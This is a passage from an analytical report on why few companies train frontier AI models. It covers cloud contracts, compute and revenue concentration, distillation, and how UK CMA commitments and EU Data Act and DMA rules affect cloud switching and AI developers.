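A developer with that much money can say no to an investor. But money does not help if there is no spare capacity, which gives the hyperscalers an advantage. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft need computing for their own AI products and could put those needs first. It also said that they might learn things about its business that would help them compete with it. FTC staff had raised a similar concern about sensitive information. The risk is greatest where a developer relies on one supplier. AWS remains Anthropic's "primary cloud provider and training partner", according to a funding announcement on the website of GIC, one of its investors. Still, Anthropic could move some of its work to Google's chips if Amazon delayed its capacity. OpenAI could not have moved work to another supplier in this way under its original agreement with Microsoft.

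Both developers now use several clouds, and each depends more on having enough computing capacity than on any single provider. The CMA's finding that customers stay with their first provider does not apply to them.

### Whether the contracts shut out a new developer

The contracts that are public do not stop cloud providers from selling to new developers. Amazon supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in both and in the French developer Mistral. The contracts also do not stop customers from buying a new developer's model, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are now on all three large clouds with no general exclusive deal.

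These contracts may still leave a newcomer paying more. A new developer that cannot promise to spend tens of billions of dollars will find it harder to get the low prices that come with long contracts, and may have to rent at short notice. Renting this way was expensive for Anthropic in its third quarter, even though the company had chosen to do it.

Borrowing is likely to cost a newcomer more too. Lenders have little evidence about how a young AI company will fare, so they ask for a higher return. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom and Google make loans cheaper for data centres that use TPUs by agreeing to bear part of the loss if Anthropic, or the data-centre company Fluidstack, stops paying. Broadcom and Google benefit because they sell more TPUs. If such a guarantee lowered the interest rate by three percentage points on $10 billion of debt, it would save $300 million a year, which a developer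 without a guarantor would have to find elsewhere.

A large supplier may well offer a promising newcomer the same help, because it wants customers for its chips and a stake in the next successful developer. Google did this for Anthropic while building its own competing models. The newcomer would probably have to accept a minimum spend, one kind of chip and perhaps some exclusivity, as OpenAI did with Microsoft when it was small. These terms would constrain it most in its early years, when it had least power to refuse them. On this evidence, the entrenchment view is right that cloud companies have a hold over young developers, but that hold comes from money and access to chips, and it has weakened as the developers have grown.

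The largest commitments could even help newcomers eventually, because established developers may want to rent out some of their computing if they have promised to buy more than they need. SpaceX is already doing something similar. The capacity it first sold to Anthropic was in Colossus 1 and 2, the data centres that xAI built to train its own models.

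## Why so few companies train frontier models

If existing contracts leave room for new developers, something else must explain why so few companies are at the frontier. The count depends on how far behind the best model a developer can be and still be included. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gave its highest score, 58, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came second with 55. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53.

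Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model on 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of such models as the time since a publicly available closed model first had the same score. On 3 December, Kimi had 337 points on the index Raschka used, a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

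By these measures, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Moonshot are within about three months of the best public model. Amazon and perhaps a few others are within six months. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gaps could be longer.

Most other estimates of the open-weight gap are longer than Raschka's. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives separate estimates for general ability and cybersecurity, and *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests.

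| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |

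The last two rows suggest that public tests overstate how capable open-weight models are. A developer can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably more reliable.

### More developers, fewer owners

More developers now have models close to the best than in 2023, when Korinek and Vipra thought GPT-4 was far ahead of everything else. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, averaged models' results on four tests and set the best result in each period to 100. In the first comparison, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5.

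The gap has fluctuated since then. In Raschka's figures, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in 2026.

Computing power is concentrated in fewer companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the five largest frontier developers were using in December 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

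| Developer | Chips in use, in H100 equivalents | Likely range | Where the computing comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Almost all rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's own |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Almost all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly Meta's own |
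| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

These add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total in operation worldwide at about 16 million, so the five probably used less than half of it. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

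### The cost of the next model

According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive known training run cost about ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023. That is still only hundreds of millions of dollars, which many large companies could afford, but a developer has to spend far more to find out what to train.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% of this went on the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that never came out. They made similar estimates for two Chinese developers that had just listed their shares. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing over a year, 22.6% of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, 12.3%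 of it on final runs.

A developer that copies what already works should need fewer experiments, so its final training runs should take up a larger share of its spending. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's share might also be close to OpenAI's if its video models were excluded. Three companies are too few for a firm conclusion, but all three used most of their research computing on something other than final training runs.

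The total computing bill has risen much faster than the cost of a single training run. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an annual rate about 90 times as high. The third-quarter spending was 58% of Anthropic's revenue, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). The bill includes the cost of answering customers as well as training.

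Market power among cloud providers could explain only a small part of a bill this size. If stronger competition cut every cloud price by 20%, four times the overcharge the CMA used as an illustration, Anthropic's annual bill would fall from about $40 billion to $32 billion. A newcomer would save the same percentage but would still need tens of billions of dollars a year to match Anthropic.

### Who earns enough to pay for it

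Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion at the end of July 2026, and OpenAI's was more than $40 billion by August. You and Bye (2026) calculate in *An update on AI's most important number* that the two companies' combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of the year. They cite an estimate of nearly $200 billion for the whole generative AI market.

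The leading Chinese developers earn far less. In September 2026, annualized AI revenue was about $4 billion at ByteDance, $2.4 billion at Alibaba, $1.8 billion at Z.ai, about $1 billion each at Moonshot and DeepSeek, and $0.8 billion at MiniMax, according to 张's article *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, which covers an Epoch AI report. Together, the six earned about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, although the figures for ByteDance and Alibaba leave out some of their AI business.

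Korinek and Vipra expected fewer companies to train frontier models if training costs grew faster than the market. So far, the market has kept up. Anthropic's computing bill has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, while their combined revenue more than quadrupled in 2025 and more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026. By that measure, the market should have at least as much room for developers as before, but two companies receive more than half the revenue and so occupy most of that room.

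Developers that earn money from their models can use it to buy more computing power, which helps them build better models and earn more. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that developers of closed models could also train directly on feedback from their users. A company that gives its model away sees little of that feedback.

### Chips and memory

The special fast memory that AI chips need now makes up 63% of the cost of their components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause was rapid buying by Anthropic and OpenAI.

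Supply is growing too. Shipments of Google's TPUs, measured by computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The five largest developers used less than half of the world's AI computing, so a shortage cannot fully explain why others have not caught up. A shortage does raise the price of chips, which most hurts companies without revenue or a long contract.

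The shortage of computing could become more of a barrier. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had a fifth of the world's computing and their share grew by a third each year, they would have about two-fifths after two and a half years and roughly four-fifths after five. Epoch AI offers this only as an illustration, but even a two-fifths share would leave newcomers competing for much less.

Chinese developers already face a harder limit because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

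### Electricity, finance and staff

OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI. Anyone building at this scale also needs a large grid connection and permits.

Limited access to power slows every company's growth, but a well-funded company can still assemble a great deal of capacity. Anthropic is getting 1.43 gigawatts from five sites of between 168 and 430 megawatts each. Its partner Fluidstack is leasing the sites from project companies set up with smaller developers, including TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner.

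Raising the money has been easier than one might expect. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, and lenders have since committed nearly that much. Broadcom has guaranteed most of the largest loan, which pays for TPUs. Investors also agreed to lend $4.5 billion without a guarantee, at 8.5% interest rather than the 5.75% charged on most of the guaranteed debt. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing.

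That conclusion applies to a company already near the front with fast-growing sales. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek is raising at least $12 billion in a round backed by the Chinese technology company Tencent. The sum is remarkable for a company with about $1 billion in annual revenue, but it would pay for less than a third of a one-gigawatt data centre. Investors are evidently willing to fund a challenger, but not yet on the scale that they fund the leaders.

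Skilled staff are also expensive. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Meta offered top researchers very large pay packages and had nearly as many chips as Anthropic at the end of 2025, but in May 2026 Epoch AI still described it as trying to catch up. So chips and high pay do not immediately put a company in front, although Meta's new team may need more time.

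### What happened to the entrants

xAI is the clearest case of a newcomer that did not depend on a cloud company for long. It rented computing from Oracle at least through 2024, but it also built its own data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2, which had the equivalent of about 550,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run in mid-2026.

The size of the run did not give xAI a lasting lead, and Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. xAI's revenue was less than $1 billion a year before SpaceX bought it. In 2026 SpaceX rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, and it has also rented capacity to Google. In October SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes to its AI business.

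xAI mainly needed money to start training frontier models, but staying at the frontier was harder. It had plenty of chips, but Anthropic could make better use of chips because it had more paying customers. Some of xAI's potential customers may have stayed with AI products from their existing suppliers, but they may equally have preferred other models.

Amazon, by contrast, runs the largest cloud business and designs its own chips, so no cloud provider could lock it in or overcharge it. Yet its model Ergo was 175 days behind the best closed models when it was released on 1 December, and it was also behind Moonshot's model. Amazon may have kept a stronger model private, or put less into Ergo than it could have. Even so, Ergo's lag is some evidence against the idea that control of the cloud is what gets a company to the frontier.

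Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's AI building programme at only 15–20% of the American level. Li (2026), in *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*, suggests that leading Chinese models may cost about a tenth as much to train as their foreign rivals. MiniMax rents all its research computing from cloud providers and Z.ai seems to rent most of what it uses, yet neither is far from the frontier.

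If the hyperscalers' hold on computing were keeping developers out, the neoclouds, independent companies that rent out chips, should have let some new ones in. But much of their supply has gone to companies already at the top. CoreWeave rents to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. 龙 reports in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* that Anthropic signed cloud contracts worth $80 billion over six years with Lambda and Nscale in August 2026. A small developer can rent from the same companies, but it has to bid against Anthropic. The neoclouds have made the leaders less dependent on the hyperscalers, but there is little sign that they have added a new frontier developer.

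### Why the followers are so close

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold about every 17 months. If computing were all that mattered, a developer with a tenth as much would be about 17 months behind. The best open-weight models are three to ten months behind, depending on the test. This comparison is rough, partly because Moonshot may spend more than MiniMax and Z.ai, but it suggests that developers with less computing make up much of the shortfall in some other way.

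In distillation, a developer puts a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a set of competition maths problems. Among a series of smaller models trained on its answers, one nearly as large scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%. A small model can learn a good deal from a large one, but it cannot acquire all of its abilities.

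Distillation is also cheap. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and said MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges. Epoch AI thinks these may have contained about 100 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. At the October 2026 price of Claude Opus 5.5, $20 per million output tokens, that much text would cost $2 million, compared with the $141 million that MiniMax's research computing cost in a year.

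Followers also copy ideas. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers produced similar models within months, sometimes with several times less computing. But the leaders can also read their rivals' papers and hire their rivals' researchers, so copying narrows the gap less than it otherwise would.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power by several times but does not close it. Even a distilled model needs long training by trial and error to reason well across many tasks, and the leaders can keep their best models private. A developer that relies on distillation needs someone else's better model to learn from, so it can follow closely but cannot take the lead. Without distillation, fewer developers would probably be within three months of the frontier.

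### AI that arrives with the cloud or the office software

Customer lock-in could still keep the number of frontier developers small. If businesses use whatever AI their cloud provider or office software offers, a newcomer may never earn enough to pay for its next model.

In July 2025, the CMA found that AI played a limited role in customers' choice of cloud provider. Eleven months later, the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) called the two companies' AI tools and partnerships "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". The Commission also thought AWS and Azure were keeping a large share of the extra demand that AI creates. The two authorities were applying different laws, and the Commission's view was preliminary. Demand for AI had also grown greatly between the two findings, so both could have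 been right at the time.

Both statements are mainly about whether AI affects which cloud a business chooses. The frontier would stay small in this way only if the cloud affected which AI the business chooses. The Commission's point about extra demand comes closest to addressing this, but a business that spends its money on AWS can still choose between several developers' models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are on all three large clouds. Moonshot has sought up to 30% of what the hyperscalers earn from offering its Kimi K3 model.

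Office software may be a stronger channel. Microsoft offers its Copilot assistant inside programs such as Word and Excel, and a company whose staff already use those programs all day may never compare Copilot with a rival. The CMA's final decision on Microsoft's business software, due by 13 February 2027, bears on this channel more directly than its cloud decision did.

Anthropic's rise suggests that the channel has limits. Its annualized revenue grew from $1 billion to $65 billion in about 19 months and overtook OpenAI's, even though Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer. The comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic counts the full price of what cloud platforms sell for it, while OpenAI counts only its share. Both companies were also already near the front.

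American businesses have also turned to Chinese models without any existing supplier pushing them to. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that companies were moving to cheaper Chinese models, and that the five most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter gives programmers access to hundreds of models through one service, so its users can switch unusually easily. Epoch AI warns that most people who use Claude do so elsewhere, so these rankings are a poor guide to the whole market.

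Developers of open-weight models earn little from wide use, because any company can run a model and sell access to it once the weights are public. When Z.ai released GLM 5.3 Flash in August 2026, twelve other companies were offering it within a day, and Z.ai's share of the model's use on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. Only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek. Businesses can use open-weight models to avoid the leading developers, but so far these models have earned their developers too little to do much to fund a new leader.

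### How much each cause explains

Revenue probably explains most of the concentration at the top, because it determines which companies can keep paying for research on this scale. Cheaper chips alone would not change that, since the leaders could use the savings to buy more. Export controls and the chip shortage explain more of the gap between the American leaders and the Chinese developers, while distillation makes that gap look smaller than it otherwise would. Finance and electricity seem to affect how fast a company can grow more than whether it can enter.

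The cost of leaving a cloud provider directly explains almost none of the concentration, because frontier developers can easily pay it. It could have a larger indirect effect through customers, particularly businesses that buy AI as part of their office software. Nobody has measured how much revenue newcomers lose this way.

The effects of revenue, computing and staff are hard to separate, because each helps a developer get more of the others. The effect of the cloud companies' money is even harder to isolate. Amazon, Google and Microsoft helped pay for OpenAI's and Anthropic's growth, and without them the frontier might have had fewer developers, or more independent ones. xAI is the closest comparison because it built its own data centres, but it ended up as part of SpaceX, renting them out to Anthropic.

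## What UK and EU measures change

UK and EU authorities have mostly tried to make it easier for businesses to leave a cloud provider or use several. Frontier developers can already afford both, so these measures will hardly affect where anyone trains a frontier model. They could still help new AI developers by cutting their costs or giving them a fairer chance with businesses that now use whatever AI comes with their cloud or office software.

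### The EU's Data Act

The Data Act covers every cloud provider that serves customers in the EU, whatever its size. Most of it has applied since 12 September 2025. A provider can ask a customer that wants to leave for up to two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to help the customer move its data and other digital assets, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer can extend the period once.

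Since January 2024, the Act has limited what a provider can charge a departing customer, including egress fees, to the provider's own costs. From 12 January 2027 it bans these charges. Even then, providers can charge a customer that keeps two clouds for sending data between them, but no more than cost.

The Act does less to help customers rebuild their software for a new provider. For IaaS, the old provider must take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results from the new one. For other services, it only has to open its interfaces and follow any common standards that the EU adopts. AWS has published a register of the data formats used across more than 200 of its services. A programmer planning a move can look up how AWS stores the data, but still has to rewrite the code that uses it.

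The ban on switching charges also does not cover early-termination penalties. Suppose a company commits to spending €3 million with its provider over three years and leaves after spending €1 million. It will pay nothing to take its data out, which might otherwise have cost €50,000, but its contract may still require it to pay the remaining €2 million.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter rules for contracts signed by 12 September 2025 if they were for custom-made services other than IaaS or were with smaller providers. The proposal kept the ban on switching charges.

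### The UK's agreement with AWS and Microsoft

The CMA's cloud investigation ended in July 2025 with a recommendation that the CMA's Board consider investigating AWS and Microsoft for strategic market status (SMS). Eight months later, on 25 March 2026, the Board decided to open an SMS investigation only into Microsoft's business software, according to the CMA's *Actions on Cloud and Business Software* (2026). On cloud services, the Board accepted steps that AWS and Microsoft had offered after talks with the CMA. The CMA's chair, Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's UK business, took no part in the decision.

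| Commitment to UK customers | Microsoft | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Free data transfers for customers that switch | For 180 days, up from 60; moving a single service now counts as switching | For 180 days, up from 90 |
| Data transfers between two clouds in use at once | At cost, now including Microsoft's premium network | At cost |
| Direct links to the other large clouds | To AWS by summer 2026 and Google by early 2027 | To Google first, then to Microsoft in summer 2026, with a free allowance |
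| Requests for technical information or features | A new process for rival providers and software companies | Existing channels |
| Legal form | A change to customers' contracts within two months | An addendum that applies automatically |

The longer period matters most to customers with a lot to move. Some moves take more than a year, so even 180 days will not cover them all at once. But if moving a single service qualifies, a bank could presumably move its systems one at a time and request free transfers for each.

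The promise to charge for multi-cloud transfers at cost is harder to value because neither company named a price. Suppose a firm pays £1,000 a month to send data from its main cloud to a second one. It would save £700 if the transfers cost the provider £300, but £100 if they cost £900. AWS has argued that outgoing traffic determines how big a network it has to build, so the saving may depend on how much of that network counts as part of the cost.

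These changes are partly due to the Data Act. Microsoft began charging at cost for ordinary multi-cloud transfers in both the UK and the EU in September 2025, when the Act took effect. Both companies also promised that UK customers would benefit from technical standards adopted under the Act. The UK therefore gets part of what the EU legislated for, but only if the two companies are willing to extend it.

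The direct links will connect the three largest clouds to one another. Microsoft said it would consider other providers if they asked, and AWS said it was open to adding them. At least at first, a customer may therefore find it harder to combine AWS with a small British provider than with Azure. Links like these make customers less dependent on any one hyperscaler, but could strengthen the three as a group.

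The CMA said it remained to be seen whether the changes would give customers more choice, and asked for further steps to make applications easier to manage across clouds. The Board reviewed progress in October 2026. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that AWS and Microsoft had cut switching fees by then, but that the CMA wanted them to do more about the remaining barriers. *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that in November the CMA sent out a questionnaire about identity systems, Kubernetes and how easily developers can switch, with answers due by 3 December. The CMA is now looking at the technical barriers that customers complained about most.

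### The case on Microsoft's business software

Microsoft offered concessions on egress fees and interoperability but made no material progress on licensing, which the CMA gave as one reason for opening the SMS case in May 2026. The case covers office software, operating systems, databases and related security services. On 16 October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft. The consultation has closed, and the CMA must decide by 13 February 2027. Adshead (2026) reported in *The £1,100 lock-in* that a parish council had responded earlier in the case.

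A designation alone would not change any price or product. The CMA would then have to impose conduct requirements or pro-competition interventions, each of which needs its own legal process. AWS and Google are therefore unlikely to pay less for Windows Server until well into 2027, if they ever do.

The CMA also wants to know whether rival AI tools can work properly with Microsoft's programs. An AI assistant for office workers is much more useful if it can read their documents, email and calendars and respects the company's rules about who may see what. Microsoft controls these connections for its customers. If Copilot has them from the start and a rival has to negotiate for each one, a customer may choose Copilot even if it prefers the rival's model. The CMA could require Microsoft to give rivals the same access. It has said businesses should be able to "mix-and-match AI software across suppliers".

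### Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers

Designation as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) normally depends on size. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026) gives the main thresholds as annual turnover of €7.5 billion or a market value of €75 billion, together with 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. AWS and Azure had avoided designation because most of their business comes from contracts with companies, which makes individual users hard to count.

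The Commission can also designate a service that falls short of the thresholds if a market investigation shows that it is an important gateway with an entrenched position. It opened investigations into AWS and Azure on 18 November 2025, gave its preliminary view on 25 June 2026, and confirmed that view on 8 December in *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*. It found that the two companies had led the market for nearly two decades, that proprietary features made them hard to leave, and that their investments in AI services were reinforcing their position. They have six months to comply and could be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

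Amazon will challenge the decision in court (Foo, 2026, *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*). Its associate general counsel, Andrew DeVore, argued that designation could deter investment and slow European organisations' access to AI (Faisal, 2026, *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*). Microsoft objected that the Commission had ignored the growth of Google Cloud and Google's Gemini models. An appeal does not automatically suspend an EU decision, so both companies should prepare to comply by June 2027.

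### Which obligations fit the cloud

The EU wrote most of the DMA with phones, app stores, search engines and social networks in mind. Kirkwood points out that few of its articles suit cloud services.

| DMA obligation | How it applies to AWS and Azure |
|---|---|
| Article 6(2): no use of business users' private data to compete with them | Fits well, since both host companies that compete with them |
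| Article 6(6): users must be free to switch between services they reach through the platform | Could stop a provider from tying its own software to its cloud |
| Article 6(9): free, continuous data portability for end users | Helps customers move data but leaves the software to rebuild |
| Article 6(13): no disproportionate conditions for ending a service | Fits exit penalties and rules on how long a provider keeps data |
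| Article 6(7): rivals must be able to connect to the same features as the gatekeeper's own products | Covers only operating systems and virtual assistants |
| Article 6(12): fair terms of access for business users | Covers only app stores, search engines and social networks |

Even an article that applies may not suit cloud customers well. Article 6(9) protects "end users", a term that describes a person with a phone better than a retailer that runs its online shop on AWS. The retailer is a business user and has to rely on a different article for access to its data.

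The largest gap is interoperability. Technical differences between clouds are the main barrier to switching, and the DMA's strongest interoperability rule does not cover cloud services. The Commission is still investigating, with help from the Dutch competition authority, whether the DMA's obligations are effective for the cloud. It opened this third investigation on the same day as the other two and has about 18 months to report, so its findings should come around May 2027, just before AWS and Azure have to comply.

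If the Commission finds a gap, it can extend some existing obligations to cloud services without new legislation, possibly including the rule on connecting products. An entirely new obligation would need approval from the European Parliament and national governments. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge, has said cloud providers may face interoperability requirements. OMI Europe wants the Commission to finish the inquiry urgently.

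Retail Gazette's *EU targets Amazon and Microsoft cloud dominance in ‘Big Tech’ crackdown* reported after the preliminary findings that AWS says the EU already regulates cloud services through the Data Act. AWS has a point about moving data, which both the Data Act and the DMA cover. But the Data Act does not stop Amazon from using what it learns about its business customers to compete with them. National authorities also enforce the Data Act, with penalties that differ between countries, whereas the Commission enforces the DMA.

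### Promises or rules

The best argument for the UK's approach is speed. An SMS investigation can take nine months. If the CMA had opened cases on cloud services in May 2026, they might have run until February 2027, and it would still have had to write the rules and consult on them. UK customers of AWS got the 180-day period on the day of the announcement. The EU's process will have taken about 19 months from opening its investigations to the compliance deadline, and Amazon's appeal could add years of litigation.

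Talks also let the CMA put customers' specific requests to the companies and adjust those requests as the technology changes. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, described this as using the regime "in a flexible, pragmatic way". Microsoft and AWS knew that the Board could still open an investigation if they conceded too little.

Critics think the companies will do as little as they can. Computer Weekly's *The UK cannot afford a box-ticking solution to cloud dominance*, an opinion piece, argues that big technology companies often find ways out of regulators' directives and that the CMA needs commitments it can enforce. In 2025 Microsoft made binding commitments to the European Commission to sell its Teams program separately from its other software. It extended them to the UK voluntarily, and the CMA cannot enforce them. Customers can enforce the terms of their own contracts, but few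 small businesses would sue over £1,000 in egress fees.

The companies' offers give the critics some support. Microsoft made concessions on egress fees, which bring in little compared with what customers spend on the cloud. It offered nothing that the CMA considered material on Windows Server licensing, which matters far more to its competition with AWS and Google. Voluntary commitments seem to work where the concession costs the company little or where another law already pushes companies in the same direction. On licensing, the CMA had to turn to its formal powers.

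The commitments at least produce evidence about why so few customers leave. Both companies agreed to tell the CMA how many customers use the new schemes and what technical requests the companies receive. Few customers used the earlier fee waivers, and the CMA thought the strict conditions might have put some off. Those conditions are now much looser. If uptake remains low, it becomes more likely that customers stay because of the technical work of switching or because they are satisfied with their provider. In that case, abolishing switching charges in the EU in 2027 will probably change little either.

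### Frontier developers

OpenAI and Anthropic would gain almost nothing from free data transfers, because egress fees are tiny beside their computing bills. Their minimum-spend contracts matter far more, and the Data Act's ban on switching charges does not cover penalties for leaving early. Article 6(13) of the DMA is also poorly suited to dealing with such contracts, because it concerns a gatekeeper's general conditions and these companies negotiated their own terms.

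The rule on business users' data could be more useful to frontier AI developers. Anthropic has warned investors that its suppliers might learn about its business and use that knowledge to compete with it. Faisal reports that a Commission official said gatekeepers could not use information from services hosted on their clouds to compete with third parties, which is close to the risk Anthropic describes.

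The DMA's protection is patchy, though. It covers services that gatekeepers provide to users in the EU, so it should protect the French developer Mistral when Mistral rents from Azure. It is less clear whether it covers a contract between Amazon and Anthropic, two American companies, for data centres in the United States. It does not cover Google's cloud, although Google has Anthropic's largest contract. Microsoft and OMI Europe have their own reasons for wanting the Commission to look at Google, but designating Google's cloud would help American developers only if the DMA reached their contracts.

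### New AI developers

Moving five petabytes out of AWS costs about $254,000 at list prices, or about 5% of a start-up's annual computing budget of $5 million. Such a company may well start on one hyperscaler's free credits and want to move its training data elsewhere when they run out. Free switching removes the transfer fee, which also makes the next provider's credits worth more because the start-up does not have to pay to move.

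A start-up might instead keep its data with AWS and rent chips from a neocloud, copying the data across whenever it trains a model. It would then count as using two clouds and pay for transfers at cost under the Data Act or the UK commitments. At-cost transfers are probably the most useful thing these measures offer a small developer, since they widen the choice of places to rent chips. The new direct links would help more if they reached the neoclouds.

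But a newcomer needs customers and billions of dollars' worth of chips to catch the leaders, and the switching rules provide neither. The rules also make cloud credits slightly less valuable to the hyperscalers that offer them, because recipients can leave more easily. If AWS and Microsoft responded by offering smaller credits, start-ups would lose some of what they had gained.

### A business choosing a model

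Egress fees do not stop a business on Azure from using an AI model on another cloud. If its staff sent a million questions a year, each with about 10,000 tokens of documents attached, the business would transfer roughly 40 kilobytes a question, or 40 gigabytes in all. At 9 cents a gigabyte, the transfers would cost $3.60, and the model would cost thousands of times more.

The work of adding a new supplier may put the business off. Its security staff have to approve the supplier, connect it to the company's identity system, and make sure that the AI cannot show one employee another's confidential files. Buying a model through the existing cloud avoids much of this. The CMA's recent questions about identity systems are therefore more relevant to the choice of AI model than its work on egress fees, though it asked them with ordinary switching in mind.

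The Microsoft case could matter even more. A company whose staff use Word, Excel and Teams might be able to give them Claude or ChatGPT inside those programs, on the same terms as Copilot. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably benefit first, because businesses already know them. Newcomers would get the same opportunity to earn revenue, which is what they most lack. If the CMA deals only with Windows Server licensing, the effect on AI would be much weaker. Customers could choose their cloud more freely, but they can already buy the leading models on all three major clouds.

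### Measures aimed at computing itself

Governments can also pay for computing or try to increase its supply, which comes closer to addressing what keeps newcomers from the frontier. The UK's public machines include Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each comparable to an H100. Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, more than 200 times as many. Under the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the UK intends to expand its public AI computing at least twentyfold by 2030. A machine twenty times the size of Isambard-AI would have about 109,000 chips, around 9% of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

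The EU's plans are larger. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. The fund would cover a little more than half a year of Anthropic's computing bill at its third-quarter rate. Spread over several sites and years, it would not enable a European developer to match the leading companies.

Public computing could still support a developer that stays close behind the frontier. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year and stayed within reach of the frontier, partly by training on other companies' models. Free computing worth that much would be less than 1% of the EU's fund. The developer would still need chips to serve its customers, and public machines mostly offer researchers and small companies a fixed amount of time for a particular project. It would also need income once the free time ran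 out, as Civo's customers do when their cloud credits end.

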